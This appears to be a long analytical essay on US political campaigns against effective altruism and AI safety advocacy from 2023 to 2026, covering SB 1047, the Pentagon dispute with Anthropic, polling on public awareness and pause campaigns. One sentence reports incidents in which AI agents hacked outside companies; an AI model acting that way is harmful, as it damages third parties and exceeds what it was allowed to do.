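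e/acc had hardly any organisation. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who went looking for allies, told The Independent that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. It did have wealthy admirers. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, among them, and identifies AI safety and effective altruism as two of e/acc's main adversaries.

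In October 2023, within days of Politico's first report, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, and wrote that impeding AI "is a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. He reasoned that if AI will save lives, anyone who delays it causes deaths. Bostrom had made a similar calculation about delay twenty years earlier, but concluded that safety should still come first. Andreessen differs mainly in thinking that AI poses no serious danger. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, soon began funding efforts to promote that view.

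### California's AI bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. Developers could also have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

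Opponents emphasized the bill's origins. Gorrell wrote in *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley*, published in the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, that the Center for AI Safety had "all but authored" the bill after taking about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. From the New World, a newsletter whose writer ran a group opposed to the bill, also named Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn as donors. The centre's lobbying arm did help to draft the bill, and co-sponsored it with two other groups. The legislature later amended it heavily.

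Pirate Wires had a better point about Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that might have sold the safety checks the bill required. A week after the newsletter reported this, he said he would give up his shares. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, made a weaker argument by linking Wiener to effective altruists through housing, an issue a San Francisco politician has ample reason to care about anyway. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more homes built, including $500,000 to one that sponsored a housing bill of Wiener's.

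The labels did not accurately describe the two sides. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union supported the bill, and Dario Amodei judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks after Anthropic had won some changes. Nancy Pelosi, other Democrats in Congress, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and OpenAI opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a 14-page letter of objections and, with Y Combinator, organised a second letter signed by 140 start-up founders. Scott Alexander called the firm's campaign dishonest on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but doubted that the firm had been the bill's most powerful opponent.

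The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size, so it would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous and would apply strict rules to large ones even when people used them for simple tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention effective altruism. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to pressure from companies that did not want to be liable for harm. Either explanation is more plausible than the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill because of its links to effective altruism. Nathan Calvin, who represented the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, called the veto disappointing in a statement on Wiener's California State Senate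 site. A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener that required large developers to publish their safety plans.

### Sacks and the political committees

David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the popular technology podcast *All-In*, became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He wanted one light set of federal rules to replace the states' laws. That summer Republicans tried to use a budget bill to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1.

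In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means that a company encourages rules it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. It's fair to suspect this of any large company that asks for regulation. The evidence in this case was poor, because the main duties in the California law Anthropic had supported fell only on Anthropic and other developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which were its large competitors.

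Sacks also called the wider network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a hostile word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity, and the rest of the phrase recalls President Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry. Scribner explains the phrase as a charge that organisations linked to effective altruism weaken the United States against its competitors by pushing for tougher regulation. It also implies that people stay frightened of AI because somebody pays them to.

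The other side had more to spend on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It reported raising $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Effective altruists raised money for him on their forums.

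Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First $20 million, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. The gift made it easier for opponents to present the company, the movement and the campaign for regulation as one enemy.

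### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks. The company forbade the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Amodei refused.

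That day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth, a member of the cabinet, announced on X that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. In the same post he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while trying to "strong-arm" the military into submission. Forlini quoted the remark alongside several newer ones almost seven months later, in September.

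Effective altruism explains very little about Anthropic's refusal. Neither of Anthropic's conditions depends on concern for future generations or fear of superhuman machines, and many civil libertarians and soldiers would accept both. Dean Ball, who had criticised the movement's part in SB 1047 and then worked in Trump's White House, condemned Hegseth's decision. By blaming an ideology, Hegseth made a contract dispute look like a question of loyalty. He had a stronger argument that did not involve effective altruism, which was that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic could answer that a supplier may decline to sell.

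### September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. They included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Curi and Caputo connect the calls to a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Only Amodei has a history with effective altruism that his opponents could use against him.

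Trump answered on Monday 14 September. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, adding that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fear of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his impeachments.

The same day, the Defense Department account @DoWCTO posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, with a promise that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". The account belongs to the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, though nobody has said who wrote the slogan. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Three days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported for Semafor that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Basu (2026), in *The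 All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls the president's position accelerationist and ties it to the circle around Sacks's podcast.

The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there, and whom Curi and Caputo do not name, had written it with the president in mind. The adviser claimed that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also brought up veganism, abortion and Bankman-Fried, named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

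Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy opponent because of his politics and his warnings. Personal dislike seems to have contributed. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird". Hostility also came from a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told the reporters that what effective altruists believe is crazy and dangerous.

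A second document attacked Amodei just before he was due to dine with Trump on Sunday 27 September. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, found that it was not an internal White House paper but could not establish who had written it. It imitated the president's style, with a capitalised "WRONG!" after the claim that Amodei had expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs as soon as this year. Amodei had said in May 2025 that this could happen within one to five years, so the writer had given only the earliest date in his range. This second document focused on party politics, accusing Amodei of attacking Trump and having close ties to Democrats.

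Trump went ahead with his dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, hours after describing his attitude to AI as "Let's go and let's win", according to *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that the president had rejected the safeguards Amodei was asking for. Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of AI doom, so the invitation suggests that their campaign had more influence on what officials posted than on whom Trump would talk to.

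### Checking the claims

Most of the attacks start from something true and then go further than the evidence does:

| Claim | Made by | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" | The memo's author | They founded or funded much of the training for AI safety work. They did not invent the fear, which Turing expressed in 1951. |
| Dario Amodei helped to found the movement | The memo's author | He was an early supporter and a friend of some founders, but did not start any of its main organisations. |
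| Open Philanthropy is the AI companies' charitable arm | Cruz | False. It gave money to OpenAI, and its main donor invested in Anthropic. |
| The Center for AI Safety wrote SB 1047 | Gorrell; From the New World | It helped to draft the bill. Wiener introduced it and legislators rewrote much of it. |
| Linked organisations push for tougher rules | Sacks | True of many. Others do technical research or take no position. |

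The memo's line about shrimp distorts how some effective altruists reason. Some do pay for the humane slaughter of farmed shrimp, but they don't think a shrimp matters more than a child. They think it may matter slightly, and that farms kill so many shrimp that a small improvement for each can add up to a good use of money. Someone who finds this absurd does disagree with them, but the memo misstates the disagreement. "Foreigners over citizens" is a similar distortion. GiveWell's charities work abroad because a donation saves more lives there, not because anyone ranks foreigners above citizens. The accusation about hypothetical people is fairer when applied to strong longtermists, though the average effective altruist is neutral about their view.

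Critics' claims about the movement's money are mostly accurate, but they omit how much others spend. The grants that critics named came to about $41 million over several years: $2.9 million and then $11.8 million for Horizon, $16 million for RAND, and about $10 million for the Center for AI Safety. Five of the largest technology companies, including Google and Meta, together spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone, according to Lazzaro. The comparison is rough because much of the $41 million paid for research and training, and the companies' lobbying figures exclude their funding of think tanks and trade groups. Coefficient's AI giving has since grown far beyond these sums, though most of the published total is for technical work and training. The movement is a large donor to AI policy, but the technology industry can easily outspend it.

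The network's mixed record in government also weakens the claim that it runs Washington. Trump revoked the order that RAND helped to write, and Newsom vetoed the bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. Later laws in California and New York were weaker than the advocates' first proposals. The advocates had a much bigger victory when 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws, but those senators included nearly every Republican, most of whom had never had a Horizon fellow.

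### Would safety rules help China?

The best case against the movement concerns its donors' political influence, not shrimp or anyone's private life. The argument is roughly that a few donors with unusual beliefs about the future pay for the researchers who describe a danger, the staff who explain it to legislators and the campaigners who demand a law. Because these groups seem independent, legislators mistake one network's opinion for a consensus. The resulting rules, on this view, bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If AI determines which country has the stronger economy and army, the donors will have weakened their own country without any voter agreeing to it.

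The first half of this criticism is serious, and the funders' own records support much of it. The second half depends on how much the rules would slow companies down. Suppose American companies lead by eight months, and safety tests delay the release of each new model by one month. If the companies keep developing the next model during the tests, the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If they have to wait for the results before starting the next one, the delays accumulate, and after eight models the lead is gone. A year-long halt in America alone would also eliminate it. Publishing a safety plan, as California now requires, reduces the lead very little, whereas a national ban on training larger models could eliminate it.

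Many people in the supposed network also want to slow China down. The Examiner, which was critical of Horizon, reported that its fellows had worked on export controls, which keep advanced chips from China, and that many effective altruists support them. Banks's bill had the same purpose. In December 2025 Congress left that bill out of its final defence act, and Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Anyone concerned chiefly with the American lead should find Trump's decision at least as worrying as a safety test. The administration could reply that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, but that is also a complicated bet about the race.

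Advocates of a slowdown also answer that they want other countries to join. Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown after the September warnings. A treaty would remove the unfairness to American companies if inspectors could detect cheating, but nobody has shown that they could do so reliably. This practical difficulty would be the same without effective altruism.

Forlini also gives less strategic motives for the campaign. A slowdown could hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted, and attacks on an odd philosophy might discredit public anxiety before it turned into law. By then the anxiety was hard to attribute to one movement. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had joined Blumenthal in 2025 to propose mandatory federal tests of advanced AI. That October Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public call to prohibit the development of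 superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, organised that call, so the old network was still creating some of the opportunities to express this anxiety. But it is very unlikely that Bannon was taking instructions from it. Voters had their own reasons to worry, including jobs and the spread of data centres, and polls showed concern well beyond the movement's few thousand active members.

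### Trump's softer line

A week after the dinner, the president began to treat AI as something the government might need to manage. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his administration's preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

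A task force is more consistent with the administration's argument about China than the word "hoax" is, because someone can take the dangers of AI seriously and still oppose any rule that would help China catch up.

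## Does the effective altruism label help or harm AI safety advocacy?

When officials posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, most Americans had probably never heard of effective altruism. The label can turn voters against AI safety only if they recognise it or learn it from the people attacking it. It can do more harm among politicians and journalists, who already know it and whose opinions have more influence.

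### How many people have heard of effective altruism?

The best evidence comes from Pulse, a survey of American adults by Rethink Priorities. About 5,600 people answered its second round between February and April 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population. They estimated that 12% of adults would say they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2% could show that they had.

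Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a list. Those who picked effective altruism had to say whether they had at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it in their own words. A vague allusion to the movement's ideas was enough to pass the looser of two tests. The stricter one required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. Less than 1% of adults would pass the stricter test.

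The list also included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% claimed to know. People evidently tick a phrase when its separate words are familiar, and "effective" and "altruism" are both ordinary words. Fewer people, 5%, claimed to know longtermism. Recognition of MacAskill and Bostrom was 1 to 2%, about the same as for a made-up person.

In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans polled were familiar with effective altruism, and that 81% of those approved of it. This better-known result was misleading. In an earlier, larger poll of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% passed the poll's strictest checks. If YouGov's sample was similar, only about 26 of the roughly 220 people who said they knew the movement really did, and the 81% approval mostly shows that people like the sound of the words.

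Far more people know about the scandal than about the movement. In early 2025, 16% of adults said they had heard of FTX and 20% said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, both slightly down from the year before. Some of these claims will be false too, but the share of people who said they had heard of the made-up person suggests not many. So most Americans who had heard of Bankman-Fried could not have explained the philosophy he said he was following.

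### What do people think of it?

Of those who knew about effective altruism, 65 to 70% viewed it positively and 20 to 28% negatively. If the respondents matched the population, only about 56 to 112 of them knew about the movement, and results from a group that small can easily be off by ten percentage points.

People who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. FTX is an obvious explanation for the gap, though people who follow financial news may also differ in other ways. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, which covers the first round in summer 2024, gives more direct evidence. Nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was, and all nine disliked the movement. They made up more than half of the respondents who knew about effective altruism and viewed it negatively.

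The survey also gave a short description of the movement to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Among Democrats, 67% responded positively and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% of Republicans. Both parties had been more positive in 2024, when 73% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans responded positively. Republican support was therefore already lower than Democratic support, and falling, well before the administration's campaign.

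These results probably show the movement at its most appealing, because the description covered reasoning, evidence and cost-effective charities, and mentioned AI only in its last few words. Someone who first heard of effective altruism from the Defense Department or from a memo about shrimp got a very different introduction.

The label's direct effect on voters must have been very small in early 2025. If 2% of adults knew about the movement and 28% of those disliked it, about one adult in 180 disliked it. Even if all of them had opposed AI safety for that reason alone, no ordinary opinion poll would have detected the effect.

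That may have changed since, but there seems to be no published poll on effective altruism from after September 2026, with one possible exception. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, writes that the movement has majority support among people familiar with its principles, citing an article in The Economist from 1 October. He gives no percentage and does not explain how familiarity was determined. He also contrasts this support with President Trump's net approval of −26%, which is hardly a fair comparison because nearly every American has an opinion of Trump, while very few know enough about effective altruism to have one.

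### Which words do people like?

Rethink Priorities has also tested the movement's vocabulary in three pilot studies. In the first, about 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each randomly described in either moderate or more controversial terms. The moderate version of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial version mentioned human extinction. Participants generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of conscious machines, but there was none for pandemics, even though its controversial version also mentioned the destruction of humanity.

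The second study divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups. One saw only a term, such as "effective altruism" or "existential risk reduction", another saw only a description of the idea, and the third saw both. This design can show whether people object to a word or to what it means. People seemed to object to both the word "longtermism" and the idea. It did poorly in all three groups, and more people named it their least favourite than any other item. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three.

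In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated several movements and causes by name and description, from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). The right-hand column shows the estimated percentage of people who would rate AI safety higher than the other item, where 50% would mean no preference.

| | Average rating | People who would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
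| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and a little below AI safety. Longtermism was the least liked item, but it still scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

The results apparently surprised people who follow these subjects. Rethink Priorities set up six betting markets on them, and bettors got four wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety. These errors are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure which words will persuade the public, though they aren't a fair test of everyone's judgment, because Rethink Priorities already knew the answers and used only questions with a clear result.

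Rethink Priorities warns against relying heavily on these studies. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and people who say they like a cause may do nothing for it. The description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the descriptions of catastrophic risk listed familiar dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. A better description of longtermism might have narrowed the gap.

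People like "AI safety" slightly more than "effective altruism", but neither Pulse nor the pilot studies tested whether associating the two loses a bill any votes, which is what advocates most need to know. Researchers could test this directly by showing two random groups the same AI bill and telling only one of them that effective altruists had supported it.

### The public was already worried

Concern about AI is far more common than knowledge of effective altruism. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An AP-NORC poll in October, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence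 is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

If only one or two adults in a hundred knew about effective altruism in 2025, it is very unlikely that most people worried about AI got that worry directly from the movement. Some may have got it indirectly, from scientists and journalists who had read Bostrom or talked to researchers Open Philanthropy funded. Others had used a chatbot or feared for their jobs.

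Forlini suggested that the administration's campaign had backfired, citing Politico's 63% as evidence that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The dates don't support this, because the Defense Department's post appeared on 14 September and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was already reporting the poll two days later. The people Politico polled had hardly any time to react to the campaign, and they had just heard the heads of the leading AI companies call for slower development.

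The concern is also shallower than a figure like 73% suggests. In the first round of Pulse, people rated AI risk in the bottom half of ten causes for importance, well below cancer research and mental health, and 60% said they worried fairly little about AI from day to day. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, observed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

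The difference between the parties may be the most important result for advocates. In 2024, Rethink Priorities found that Republicans and Democrats rated the importance of AI risk about equally, which is unusual for issues involving technology and regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 24-point gap does not measure how much opinion has changed, but it is what one would expect if fear of AI were becoming a partisan issue.

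The label could probably do the most harm by leading Republican voters to see people who worry about AI as the other side's people, even if those voters don't know what effective altruists believe. Forlini reports that some observers feared the attacks could break up the agreement on AI rules that was quietly forming between the parties. Advocates who want Republican votes therefore have good reason to care about the label.

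### Explaining the movement openly

In autumn 2026 the movement's best-known representatives decided to answer their critics. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, as eNCA reported. He thought the movement could explain itself better, and that the attacks had made people curious enough to listen. He cited attendance at its New York conference in mid-October as evidence that effective altruism was recovering from the FTX years. He also said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", although AI safety was the cause it currently emphasized most.

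Olvera, a former diplomat who attended one of the movement's conferences in 2017, took a similar approach in early October by listing things the movement had paid for. The list included bans on pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves, efforts to remove lead from paint and turmeric, the final trial of a malaria vaccine, and sewage testing to catch new diseases early. Few voters of either party would object to these. Olvera complained that much of the movement was staying silent while the administration and the press defined it by AI.

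Olvera also tried to distinguish most of the movement from its "doomers", the wing of AI safety that thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. Olvera called them a loud minority, and suspected that many of them privately believe the chance is smaller but express certainty to make people act. This is a serious charge, because the public would be right to stop trusting people who exaggerate a danger. But the only evidence for it is Olvera's impression from many conversations. It also seems unfair to the wing's most prominent member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been giving much the same warning for about twenty years, though most of his audience ignored it.

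Singer's reply, later in October, was more combative. He accused the administration of attacking the movement in bad faith, and compared the 340,000 lives that GiveWell's donors are expected to save with the deaths that researchers attribute to American cuts in foreign aid. He added that he was not a doomer himself and believed AI could go well. His reply is an effective answer to the claim that the movement does no good, but it will be less persuasive to Republicans because he ends by attacking the president's record just before an election.

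Singer's article also shows how hard it is to explain AI safety in passing. He defines a misaligned AI as one with a propensity to want to destroy humanity. Few researchers would accept that definition, because they usually worry about something closer to Bostrom's paperclip factory, where the harm is a side effect. Critics have mocked the idea of angry machines for years, and a well-meaning summary like this from one of effective altruism's founding figures makes that easier.

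Effective altruism is also difficult to explain because nobody has the authority to speak for it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP he was glad that the movement has no leader, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". When opponents quote whichever member sounds strangest, defenders can only reply that this person doesn't represent them.

### Keeping the work and dropping the name

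Since FTX collapsed, many effective altruists have kept promoting the movement's ideas without using its name. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, attributes this mainly to Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy's change of name and the Amodeis' statements that they are not effective altruists have added to the impression that the movement's own members avoid the label.

The polls give this strategy some support. People like "AI safety" at least as much as any of the movement's own terms, and they can understand it without a theory about the distant future. A campaigner who asks a senator to require safety tests gains nothing by first explaining impartial concern for all sentient beings. The effective altruist label would also be inaccurate for many people in the field. A chip expert who has never taken the giving pledge and doesn't care about shrimp welfare isn't hiding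 anything by declining the label.

Disavowing the label works badly for people with a long history in the movement, because journalists can look up that history. The denials then become news themselves, and the public may conclude that there was something to hide. Opponents also keep using the label after their targets have given it up. The administration's attacks came ten months after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks denied being an advocate of effective altruism, but Pirate Wires still called California's SB 1047 "Effective Altruism's AI Bill".

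Rethink Priorities added a footnote to its framing studies saying that it did not want advocates to disguise their true beliefs. An organisation can follow that advice and still leave the movement's name out of its leaflets if it publishes who funds it and its staff answer honestly when asked about their connections. Voters have a reasonable interest in knowing who paid for a policy proposal, but much less in whether its author identifies with a philosophy.

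Dropping the name also harms those who keep it. If moderate and successful members stop calling themselves effective altruists, the public will associate the name mainly with Bankman-Fried and whoever still uses it. Quietly dropping it may be sensible for each person, but together these decisions make Robinson's job harder.

### Campaigns of their own

A third group of advocates has taken the argument to the public without relying on the movement. The best known are MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. All four want governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI, at least until someone can show that it is safe. Most of the research Coefficient funds, by contrast, assumes that development will continue.

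MIRI's turn to public campaigning was the most surprising, since it had spent most of its existence on mathematics that few people could follow. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that its main line of research had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should agree to shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They proposed a treaty under which owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 would require international monitoring.

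Yudkowsky and Soares's book won support from people well outside the movement, including the retired American general Jack Shanahan and the actor Stephen Fry. Ben Bernanke, who later joined Anthropic's trust, also recommended it. But according to Olvera, MacAskill found the book and its arguments disappointing. In his review, MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had hardly changed their case in response to modern machine learning or earlier criticism.

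Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with MacAskill mainly about how much people can learn before it is too late. They argue that engineers can practise only on systems too weak to kill them, and will then have to succeed on the first attempt with one that can. MacAskill expects more gradual progress, in which researchers can study each generation of AI to learn about the next and use it to help make the next one safe. The safety research that Coefficient funds is a good investment if MacAskill is right, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most of it will fail when it matters and a halt is the only sensible policy.

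PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, organised a small protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. It relies on volunteers and has groups in many countries. Its American counterpart is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former Rethink Priorities employee who now criticises effective altruists for training people to work at AI companies. Both are funded mainly by individual donors and are tiny compared with the organisations that Coefficient supports. Protest suits people without the technical skills to win a research fellowship, whether they fear extinction or losing their jobs. Many effective altruists are uncomfortable with protest, partly because slogans leave out probabilities and partly because they want AI companies to keep listening to them.

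ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London in 2023, concentrates on legislators. Its staff brief them individually and ask them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so, including the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. Miotti previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company whose co-founder, Connor Leahy, persistently criticized the idea that people who fear AI should help to build it. In 2024 Miotti and several colleagues proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence to give governments time to build institutions that could control it.

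The Future of Life Institute has by far the most money of the four. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper, though nobody could have sold that many at full price. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded and leads the institute, organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter attracted over 30,000 signatures, but no company paused. Tegmark has also argued against Dario Amodei's hope that democracies can stay safe by building powerful AI first, calling this a race that nobody can win because nobody knows how to control such AI.

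Steve Bannon was joined in signing the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported it. No effective altruist group could easily have brought these signatories together. A separate campaign has the clear advantage that people who would never join effective altruism can sign a statement of two or three lines without accepting anything else.

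These groups are less separate than they look. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14 million between 2016 and 2020, and Jaan Tallinn has backed both ControlAI and the institute he helped found. When MIRI asked the public for $6 million in late 2025, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. An opponent diagramming the "Doomer Industrial Complex" can therefore include nearly all of them. But the groups don't depend on Coefficient's continued approval, so they can criticise Anthropic and Coefficient's grants more freely than most of the field can. Tallinn's position is odder, since he led Anthropic's first investment round and now helps pay for campaigns that would stop its most ambitious work.

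Their demands also go further than many voters want. A temporary pause fits the wish to slow AI down that CBS News found, and nearly everyone accepts independent safety standards, but MIRI's treaty would stop the most advanced development altogether. The Future of Life Institute commissioned and published a more favourable poll, in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. But few people will approve of a dangerous machine that nobody has proven safe, and far fewer may support a ban once its opponents have told them what they would lose in medicines, jobs or the race with China.

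Moderate advocates disagree about whether such campaigns help them. A call to ban superintelligence can make a bill that only requires safety plans look modest, and legislators may pass the bill to show that they have done something. But the call can also let opponents describe every safety bill as a step towards a ban, as Olvera fears. Social scientists have found that radical groups in other movements sometimes won concessions for moderate ones and sometimes discredited them. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger for AI.
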